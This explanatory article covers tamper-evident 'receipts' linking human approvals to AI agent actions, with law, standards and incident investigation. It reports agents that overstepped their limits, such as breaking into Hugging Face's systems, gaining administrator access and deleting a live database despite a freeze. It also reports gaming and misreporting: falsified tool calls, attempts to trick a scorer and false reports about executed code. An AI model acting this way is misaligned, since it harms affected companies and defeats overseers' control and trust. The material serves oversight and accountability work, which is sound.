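A company that wants signed records can add a library to its agent. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes one such library, a free Python package that works with five agent frameworks, including OpenAI's. For each action, Asqav creates a signature, a link to the previous entry's hash and an RFC 3161 timestamp. It signs with ML-DSA-65, a US standard designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

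Asqav lets developers mark any function in their program for signing. If they marked the function that starts `cleanup.sh`, Asqav would sign a record of that call. The record would not include the three deleted invoices unless the function detected the deletions and added them.

Asqav can also block actions before they run. If a developer forbids `data:delete:*`, for example, the library refuses any action whose label matches that pattern. But it checks the label, so a clean-up that deletes data under the label `script:run` would presumably go ahead. Developers can also require a minimum number of people to approve critical actions.

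João André Gomes Marques, who created Asqav, told Help Net Security that "the chain breaks and verification fails" if someone alters or omits an entry. But as with halo-record, a chain alone doesn't reveal actions that were never logged or the deletion of its newest entries. Someone with the signing key could also rebuild the chain, though the outside timestamps would make it hard to backdate.

The protection therefore depends on who holds the private key, and the article doesn't say where it is. The library has a local signing mode for when it can't reach its API, which suggests that signing normally involves a remote service. If that service holds the key, the company has to trust the service but can't easily forge entries itself. If the key is on the company's server, an administrator or the agent might be able to use it. Local signing also weakens the timestamps, because an outside service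 can't stamp an entry until the connection returns. The stamp would show only that the entry existed by then.

The article's account of what Asqav can detect comes from Marques, and the article reports no independent test. A company considering Asqav should therefore at least try deleting the last entry and rebuilding the chain with its own key.

### From telemetry to a receipt

Telemetry from Claude Code or Codex supplies the identifier, the decision, the time and the outcome. A team that wants receipts has to add the hashes, the signatures and the evidence of what changed. The evidence is probably the most work to add, because neither product provides it for shell commands.

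Both products can run a team's own program before a tool call, through what they call hooks. In Claude Code, the hook receives the same `tool_use_id` as the telemetry. A hook that runs before the tool can itself decide whether to allow the call, so it may run before the person has answered, too early to record the approval. An application built with Anthropic's agent software can instead handle the permission request in its own code. For the clean-up, the team would have to:

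1. **Build the manifest.** The application hashes `cleanup.sh` and combines that hash with the arguments and the permitted folder, which it has to obtain separately because the command doesn't contain it.
2. **Record the approval.** The application shows the manifest to the approver and stores her decision with the manifest hash, preferably signed with her own key. It marks standing approvals as such, and gives software approvals a different label.
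3. **Check again before the run.** Another hook may have rewritten the command, and someone may have edited the script. The application recomputes the hashes and refuses to continue if they differ.
4. **Write the opening entry.** This contains the approval hash and the `tool_use_id`. The application stores it before the tool starts and doesn't rely on the telemetry's batches.
5. **Record the effects.** A file tracer or a pair of snapshots covers all of `/srv`, and the closing entry lists the changes, the exit state and the observation boundary.
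6. **Sign outside the agent's process.** A separate program, under an account that the agent can't use, signs and chains the receipts and reports regularly to a witness.
7. **Keep the originals.** The team stores the manifests, the scripts and the lists of deleted files for as long as it keeps the receipts. It also keeps the telemetry, since the `tool_use_id` leads an investigator to the prompt that started the clean-up.

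## What do laws and standards require of such records?

None of the laws and draft standards covered here expressly requires a record that ties a person's approval to the run that followed. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs but doesn't require them to be tamper-evident. Two older US rules come closer to requiring such a record. The drug regulator requires companies to link each electronic signature to the signed record, and the securities regulator requires stockbrokers to preserve records in a way that either prevents changes or allows the original to be recovered.

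### What the EU AI Act requires in logs

The Act's logging rules apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and AI inside regulated products. An agent that only deletes old files would presumably fall outside both groups, so the company in the clean-up example might have no duty under the Act to log the run. An agent that sorted job applications and deleted the rejected ones would probably be covered.

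Article 12 states that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", in the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or changes to it that its original assessment didn't foresee
- helping the provider, the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it after sale
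- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

For most systems, the Article does not specify which fields to log. The provider must decide which events are relevant, and could reasonably log an agent's errors and tool calls without recording the exact action that a person approved.

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An approval prompt is one way to do this, but a stop button may be enough. The Article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, or the system to record the person's decision.

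*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of Article 12, under which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share. According to the paper, these logs miss many serious failures that come from how people and AI systems work together, for example when nobody is sure who should check a result. If regulators agreed, a provider would probably have to log approvals and refusals too. But Article 12 doesn't mention either, and a provider could answer that its tool-call logs already help to identify risks.

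In the Act's original 2024 text, Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for as long as the system's purpose requires, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the clean-up agent were high-risk, the company would have to keep the log of the 14 September run until at least the middle of March. A customer who first noticed the missing invoices in June might find that the company had already lawfully deleted the log.

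Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, hashes or any other protection against changes. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for the whole system, and a regulator might expect that to include the logs. But security against intruders wouldn't stop the company from rewriting a log on its own server.

### Naming the people who verify a biometric match

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a watchlist. Under Article 12(3), the log of such a system must contain at least:

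1. the start and end of each use
2. the reference database that the system searched
3. the input data that led to a match
4. the identity of the people who verified the result

The fourth item refers to Article 14(5), which bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

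This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the approval half of a receipt, since it requires a human decision before an action and a log that names the people who made it. But the log doesn't have to include what each person decided, when they decided it, or what the deployer did next. Suppose security guards stop a man at a stadium after one person confirms the match, and a second person confirms it ten minutes later. The guards acted too early, but a log with only the four required items would look the same as if they had waited. Adding the time of each confirmation and a record of the stop would reveal the breach. A hash of both confirmations inside the record of the stop would also show which decisions the guards relied on.

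### When the duties begin

Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved that date to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 12, as the updated text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page shows.

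One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that this made compliance more burdensome than expected.

### The draft standards for AI logs

Two standards are meant to fill in the details that Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

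On 5 June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and that neither it nor the European standard was finished. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but gives no publication date (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 May 2027, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* by CEN, the European standards body. If CEN keeps to that date, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

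The November 2025 draft of the international standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes tamper-evidence optional by listing checks for log tampering among the things that logging "can include". Its binding requirements are more general. The organisation must identify what its logs need to protect their integrity and confidentiality, and protect the information in a way that accounts for the different purposes of logging. Neither requirement specifies a method, so a company could conclude that ordinary access controls are enough.

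One requirement in the same draft could cover the link between an approval and a run. Logging must make it possible to trace connections between events and log entries, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A company whose agent can permanently delete a customer's files would struggle to argue that it doesn't need to know which approval a deletion relied on. The requirement doesn't specify how to record the link, so a shared identifier like those in Claude Code's and Codex's events could satisfy it.

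According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, the draft also requires logging when users or operators intervene. Depending on the final wording, this might include approvals and refusals. The draft lets outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can keep the logs secure. A customer who wanted to check the clean-up herself would still need the company's consent or a legal right to the records.

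The European draft's definition of traceability for Article 12 requires logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". A receipt has a different aim, which is to link what the agent ran to what a person approved. An agent sold for deleting old files might stay within its intended purpose when it deletes three old invoices outside `/srv/exports`, even if the person had approved deletions only in that directory.

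The European draft goes beyond the six-month minimum for retention in at least one situation. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider's logging must cover the period until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, so the loss of three invoices might not count. It also has a clause on log protection, so the finished standard may require more protection than Article 12 does. A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. Its public comment period ends on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

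### Electronic signatures in 21 CFR Part 11

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic approvals under Part 11, published in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). The rules apply to electronic records that drug companies and others keep under FDA regulations, such as a test result signed off by a laboratory manager.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Signature manifestations* (2020) requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The next provision requires signatures to be linked to their records, so that nobody can use ordinary means to cut out or copy a signature to falsify another record.

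The clean-up receipt would need some changes to comply. It identifies the approver only as `staff-118`, so the company would have to show her printed name whenever somebody displayed or printed the record. It could no longer show her name if it deleted the table that matches staff numbers to names to meet a data-protection duty. The receipt also contains the recorder's signature but not the approver's. Her signature over the manifest hash would supply the link.

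But Part 11 doesn't require such strong protection. It defines electronic signatures separately from digital ones, and a user name and password can be enough to sign. A company might therefore link the signature to the record in its database without hashes, as long as employees couldn't easily transfer the signature to another record.

Part 11 requires a link between a signature and the record that the person signed, which for the clean-up would be the manifest. It doesn't expressly require the company to connect the manifest to the separate execution record. One provision comes close by requiring companies to have written policies that hold people responsible for "actions initiated under their electronic signatures" (eCFR). A company can't apply this policy to an agent's actions unless it knows which signature each action relied on, and an approval hash in the execution record would identify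 that signature.

Part 11 also requires computer-generated, timestamped audit trails that record when somebody creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier content. If the three invoices had been laboratory results, the audit trail would have had to cover their deletion, so such a trail could supply the touched resources in a receipt.

But the FDA hasn't fully enforced this part of the rules. In 2003 it announced that it would not, for the time being, enforce Part 11's own requirements for audit trails, validation, record retention and record copying, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2026), a software company's guide. Other FDA record-keeping rules still apply, and the four exceptions don't include the rule on linking signatures.

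### Broker-dealer records in SEC Rule 17a-4

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, preserve required records. Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms had to keep electronic records in a write-once format, which nobody can overwrite or erase. The amendment, with a compliance date of 3 May 2023, lets firms use an audit trail instead.

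According to SEC staff guidance, a firm that chooses the alternative needs a system that "permits the recreation of an original record" if somebody alters or deletes it. FINRA (2022), the industry's self-regulator, adds that the system must be able to transfer copies of a record together with its audit trail. An examiner can therefore see both the record and its history.

A firm that had to keep its receipts under Rule 17a-4 would need write-once storage or a system that preserved every earlier version. This is a stronger requirement than tamper-evidence, because hash chains and witnesses can expose a change to the clean-up receipt but can't restore the original.

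The rule could also have protected the invoices themselves if a broker-dealer had been required to preserve them. Write-once storage would have prevented the script from deleting the preserved copies. Under the alternative, the firm could have recreated them. Neither option would have shown whether a person had approved the deletions, because the rule protects each record but doesn't require a link between an approval and an action.

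### How a receipt log compares with the rules

| Rule | What a receipt log can contribute | What the rule asks for beyond the receipts | Does it require a link between approval and run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | A record of approved actions and their effects | Other events relevant to risk and monitoring | No |
| AI Act, Article 12(3) | The people who decided, and the times of the run | The reference database and the input that led to a match | No |
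| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Connected, timestamped entries | Other relevant events, such as attacks and errors, and documentation of the logging system | Only if managing the risk requires it |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | A signature tied to the manifest, if the approver signs it | The signer's printed name, and audit trails for regulated records | No, only between a signature and its record |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Evidence that somebody changed a record | Write-once storage, or the ability to recreate the original | No |

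A receipt log alone wouldn't satisfy Article 12, because receipts cover only actions. A recruitment system that ranks applicants unfairly may never request approval or run a tool, so it would produce no receipts, but the provider would still have to log events that help identify the problem. For agents that do act, a full receipt could supply much of the information that the draft standards call for, if the company kept it long enough.

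Companies can generally meet all five rules without linking an approval to what the agent ran. AARM, the specification for controlling agents, goes further than any of them by requiring the action, any approval and the outcome in one signed record. But AARM isn't a law, so a customer who wants this evidence about her files would probably have to require it in her contract.

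## How do receipts help to explain an incident?

Receipts help investigators see where an action went wrong. A person may have approved something harmful, the agent may have run something other than what the person approved, the agent may have acted without approval, or the outcome of the run may be unknown. Each case needs a different fix. Receipts don't show why an agent proposed an action or why a person approved it, so investigators also need transcripts, other systems' logs and interviews.

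### Four findings and what to repair

| What the receipt shows | Example | Where to look next | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, and ran as approved | A person approves deleting a folder that the company still needs | The prompt, the approver's knowledge and the reason for the agent's proposal | A clearer prompt, a second approver or a ban on the action |
| Diverged from its approval | The clean-up script deletes three invoices | The script, its arguments and its surroundings | Tighter account permissions and a check just before the run |
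| No valid approval | `r-0197`, the orphan run | The route by which the action avoided the approval step | Closing that route and replacing the credentials |
| Outcome unknown | The file server loses power during a clean-up | The current state of the files or services | Restoring or finishing the work, and making retries safe |

A run can fit more than one row. If `r-0197` had also lost its closing entry, the company would have to find out both how the run went ahead without approval and what it changed. The company should look into the changes first, since someone might otherwise repeat a payment or work with half-deleted files.

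Sorting incidents this way helps a company avoid fixes that wouldn't have worked. More approval prompts would not have saved the three invoices, because the person had agreed only to deletions in `/srv/exports`. Limiting the script's account would have saved them, but it wouldn't help when a person approves deleting the wrong folder.

When a harmful run matches its approval, investigators have to work out what led the agent to propose it. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes this kind of search for SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs. SWE-agent read a GitHub bug report containing invisible malicious instructions and followed them, making the target software wait 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, before showing its user interface. The analyst started from the changed source code and looked for functions that apply code changes. A query returned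 a single path through 21 functions, from the one that fetched the bug report to the one that applied the change. If a person had approved that change, the receipt would have shown that the run matched the approval, but the investigator would still have needed to trace the path to find the bug report.

### The clean-up, from receipt to repair

The receipt for the clean-up shows that the approved script ran with the approved arguments, so the cause must be how the script works or what was on the server. The investigator reads the saved copy of the script, lists the contents of `/srv/exports` and finds the directory link.

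She then needs to know when somebody created the link. More than 28 minutes passed between the approval and the start of the run. If the link already existed when the person approved the action, the software that built the manifest could have found it and warned them. If a colleague added it during the wait, only a check just before the run could have caught it. The receipt doesn't contain the link's date, but the file server may, and the previous night's backup would show whether the link existed by then.

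In either case, the company should stop the account `svc-files` from deleting anything in `/srv/invoices`, because that protects the folder from every script that uses the account. It should also change the script so that it doesn't follow links. The list used to compute the second `file_list_hash` contains the names of the three invoices, so staff can restore them from the backup and tell the customer.

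#### Finding other affected runs

The same script may have done similar damage elsewhere, so the investigator makes two searches of the log:

1. **By artifact hash.** A search for `2e77...b95c` returns every recorded run of exactly this script, even if someone had renamed it or copied it to another server. For each run, she compares the touched resources with the permitted ones.
2. **By touched resource.** A search for `/srv/invoices` returns every recorded run that changed that folder, whichever program made the change.

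Suppose the first search returns nine runs on three servers, and two of those runs deleted files outside the approved folder. The second search returns one of those two and a run of `archive.sh`, a different script that followed the same link, so both searches are needed to find all the damage.

Both searches can miss runs. If someone added a comment to the script, the new copy would have a different hash but the same fault, so the investigator should also search for the script's name and compare the saved copies. A run's receipt may also list no changes in `/srv/invoices` because the recorder didn't cover that folder. She should check the observation boundary of each apparently clean run and treat the run as unresolved if the boundary excluded the folder.

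### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. No person had approved the intrusion. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

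The investigators had to rely on ordinary logs and transcripts, so the case shows how much people can reconstruct without receipts. Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Blogger skybrian's post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes these figures and gives the period as 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the total may be higher.

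*Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer, explains that Hugging Face combined its own logs with agent logs recovered from an outside system. An agent's log can show the commands the agent sent, and the platform's log can show which of them had an effect. Investigators could have matched these records by hash if they had had receipts, but they presumably had to rely on times, commands and credentials instead.

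#### Language models as readers

Both Hugging Face and METR, one of the outside evaluators that examined the incident, used language models to read the records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 logged events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had used, and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours, and Hugging Face estimates the same work would usually take days. The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis.

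Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines so that the stolen credentials in the logs would not leave them. Companies that expect to investigate agents may want to test such a model in advance, as Hugging Face recommends.

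METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident from OpenAI's side. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. METR counted about 1,200 agents in these exchanges and found that about 700 took part in the attack.

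The transcripts had gaps that a receipt log is meant to prevent. They included approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. METR estimated those times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To measure completeness, the investigators took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, though METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification.

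Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, so METR gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that it spent about $400,000 in computing credits. METR lists three reasons to doubt their analysis:

- **Errors.** One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.
- **Bias.** The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.
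- **Possible deception.** METR saw no specific case of lying but couldn't rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

One example of bias involves approval. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project. The first analysis agent did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that even the first account might be too harsh because the other agents had approved the change. An approval record that identifies the approver as software would prevent this confusion. A program could then check for human approvals without interpreting any conversation.

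METR also thinks that it couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Receipts would reduce the reading, because an ordinary program can match hashes and list exit states for 17,600 actions. Investigators would still need people or language models to interpret the agents' reasoning, and they should check any important finding against the original records. *SEC536*, a page from the security training organisation SANS, advises rebuilding machines from copies known to be clean rather than relying on "a possibly hallucinated attack path".

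#### What public traces can prove

Outsiders who lack the operator's logs must rely on what the agents left behind. HiddenLayer found 544 files and other objects in two public repositories that the agents had used, and retrieved 510 of them. They include tools, command output and stolen files, but cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. A tool's code shows that an agent prepared it, but not that it ran. Saved command output is better evidence that something ran, if the file is genuine. HiddenLayer acknowledges that studying the files can't independently prove where they came from. It also warns that its data doesn't show how the intrusion began, and that the absence of those steps from the data doesn't mean they didn't happen.

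*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) describes a similar limit in the records of a separate incident. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, agents in another OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. Lütje analysed 14,591 saved page revisions and about 5.2 million entries from the wiki's request log. He cautions that the log shows which pages the agents requested, but not whether the pages arrived or influenced what the agents did next.

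Lütje's own first analysis claimed too much in this respect. Many agents had started adding a certain kind of marker to their pages. Of the newcomers that later adopted a marker, 40.2% had earlier requested other pages that contained one, compared with 31.7% of the newcomers that didn't adopt one. He first took this as a sign that the practice had spread through those pages, but withdrew that interpretation because other explanations also fit the figures. *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026), a study of the same wiki, similarly warns that the agents may never have opened some of the web addresses they posted.

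Even a complete set of files can be misleading. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested coding agents on projects containing a file that a program would mistakenly load instead of a trusted one. The file's harmful code ran in 62 trials. The agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports, and in 3 of those they denied that the code had run, in one case even though an independent audit had recorded 19 executions. In another trial the code didn't run, but the agent saved its report where the code would have left a mark. The researchers could tell these cases apart only by connecting the agents' commands to an independent history of file changes, which is roughly what an execution record contains.

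### What receipts could have answered

Receipts could have helped OpenAI find out sooner that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. According to Simon Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline from a video about the incident, OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been, because the intruder had used them. With a log of the resources its agents had touched, OpenAI could have searched for Hugging Face's addresses as soon as it read the disclosure. Hugging Face couldn't have searched the log itself, because it would have belonged to OpenAI.

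Receipts could also have shown which actions were outside the agents' permission. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so nobody could have approved each action. Instead, the staff who started the evaluation would have needed to sign a standing permission that listed the allowed targets. Any action against Hugging Face would then have failed the scope test. To stop the agents, somebody would have had to run that test while they were active.

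METR also doesn't know why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Closing entries that recorded each run's exit state would at least have shown whether it timed out, crashed or was stopped deliberately. METR could have identified the runs with no known ending, because they would have had an opening entry but no closing one.

All of this would have required a recorder that the agents couldn't reach. METR considers it unlikely that agents altered the stored messages but can't rule it out, partly because OpenAI reported that the agents had gained administrator access to a relevant system before staff copied the data on 20 July. If a witness had received the log's latest hash every few minutes, investigators could have determined whether anyone had changed the earlier entries. The recorder would still have missed some effects of the agents' work on other companies' machines, so investigators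 would also have needed Hugging Face's logs.

#### What receipts could not have answered

A log of actions doesn't explain motives. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded from its forensic work that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR found that they most often joined because they were curious about how the automatic scorer worked and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of them already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scorer also checked their method. The same actions fit all three accounts. To choose between them, investigators have to read the agents' reasoning, which may be inaccurate.

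Receipts also leave out human decisions that don't approve a specific action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. No tool call was pending their approval, so an ordinary receipt system would not have recorded their decision. A company can close this gap by creating a separate approval record whenever someone decides to let an agent continue after an alert, with the person's name, the time and a copy of what the alert showed.

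### METR's proposals for incident inquiries

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of serious incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026.

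An inquiry would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed. It would also ask whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour. Finally, it would assess whether the company's planned repairs address it.

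Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Receipts would help most with the narrower inquiry, since they already contain the times, outcomes and permissions but no information about training.

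METR's work at OpenAI was much narrower than METR had proposed. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's internal investigation and the planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the cases it marks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents. A signed and witnessed log would meet part of this concern, but it would not guarantee access to the records.

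### A deleted database and the missing approval

In the Hugging Face case, everyone agrees that no person approved the intrusion. In ordinary business incidents, it can be less clear whether anyone approved what the agent did. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public cases, describes an incident from July 2025 on Replit, a platform for building software. A coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes.

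The user's instructions and the agent's access conflicted. The instructions prohibited changes, but the agent evidently had credentials that allowed it to delete the database. Someone who looked only at the permissions could argue that the deletion was authorised, while the user could point to the conversation. The missing record is an approval record for the deletion itself, with the agent's run linked to it by hash. It could have led to one of three findings:

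- Somebody approved this exact deletion despite the freeze. The company should then examine what the prompt showed and whether the approver had the authority to make an exception.
- A standing permission from before the freeze was still valid. The software should then suspend such permissions when a freeze begins.
- There was no approval, or somebody had refused. The software should then hold back any deletion until it finds a valid approval.

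An agent's own statement about its authority would be a poor substitute for a receipt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested whether coding agents obey a file of written rules, and scored the evidence they left about what someone had authorised and what the agents had done and checked. Its author rejected the statements about authorisation most often, removing 27 of 64 provisional points. In each rejected case, the agent had referred to its task or the rules file in a way that would not have held up in an audit.

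The registry marks details that its sources don't establish, which is useful when the main evidence about an incident is one side's account. A company can do the same in its own incident reports by writing "no approval record found" instead of "unauthorised", unless it knows its store of approvals is complete.

### Does a matching receipt blame the approver?

A receipt can make an approver look more responsible than she was. Suppose `staff-118` had approved a clean-up of `/srv/invoices`, thinking the folder held only duplicates. If the script then deleted the files and every check matched, the company could tell the customer that its software worked correctly and that an employee made a mistake. She may have had a vague prompt, little training and a hundred other requests to answer that day, but the receipt would show only her staff number beside the word "approved".

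Leaving out her name would protect her, but it would also hide who had the power to stop the action. A better answer is to record enough about the approval for investigators to examine it as closely as the run. Besides the hash of what appeared on the screen, the clean-up receipt should contain the time when the prompt appeared, so that investigators can calculate how long the approver had it in front of her:

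```json
{
  "display_hash": "sha256:c83a...07d4",
  "displayed_at": "2026-09-14T14:02:38Z",
  "decided_at": "2026-09-14T14:02:41Z"
}
```

The approver answered after three seconds, so if the prompt was a page long, she can't have read it properly. Investigators should then look at her other approvals before blaming her. If she answered 140 prompts that day, refused none and took about two seconds over each, the company had set up a process that nobody could have followed carefully. If several colleagues had approved the same prompt just as quickly, its wording or the number of requests is a more likely cause than one person's carelessness.

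The saved screen can also show that an approver wasn't at fault. In the original clean-up, the prompt named `/srv/exports` but didn't mention the directory link. The saved copy would prove that `staff-118` couldn't have learned about the invoices from the prompt, however long she looked at it.

The length of time a prompt stayed open may not show how carefully the approver read it. A prompt may stay open for ten minutes because the approver went to lunch, while someone who has checked the same request every week may need only three seconds. Employees who know that their managers watch these times may also leave prompts open to appear careful. The company should use these times only to investigate incidents and design prompts, and should ask the approver what she understood before deciding who was at fault.
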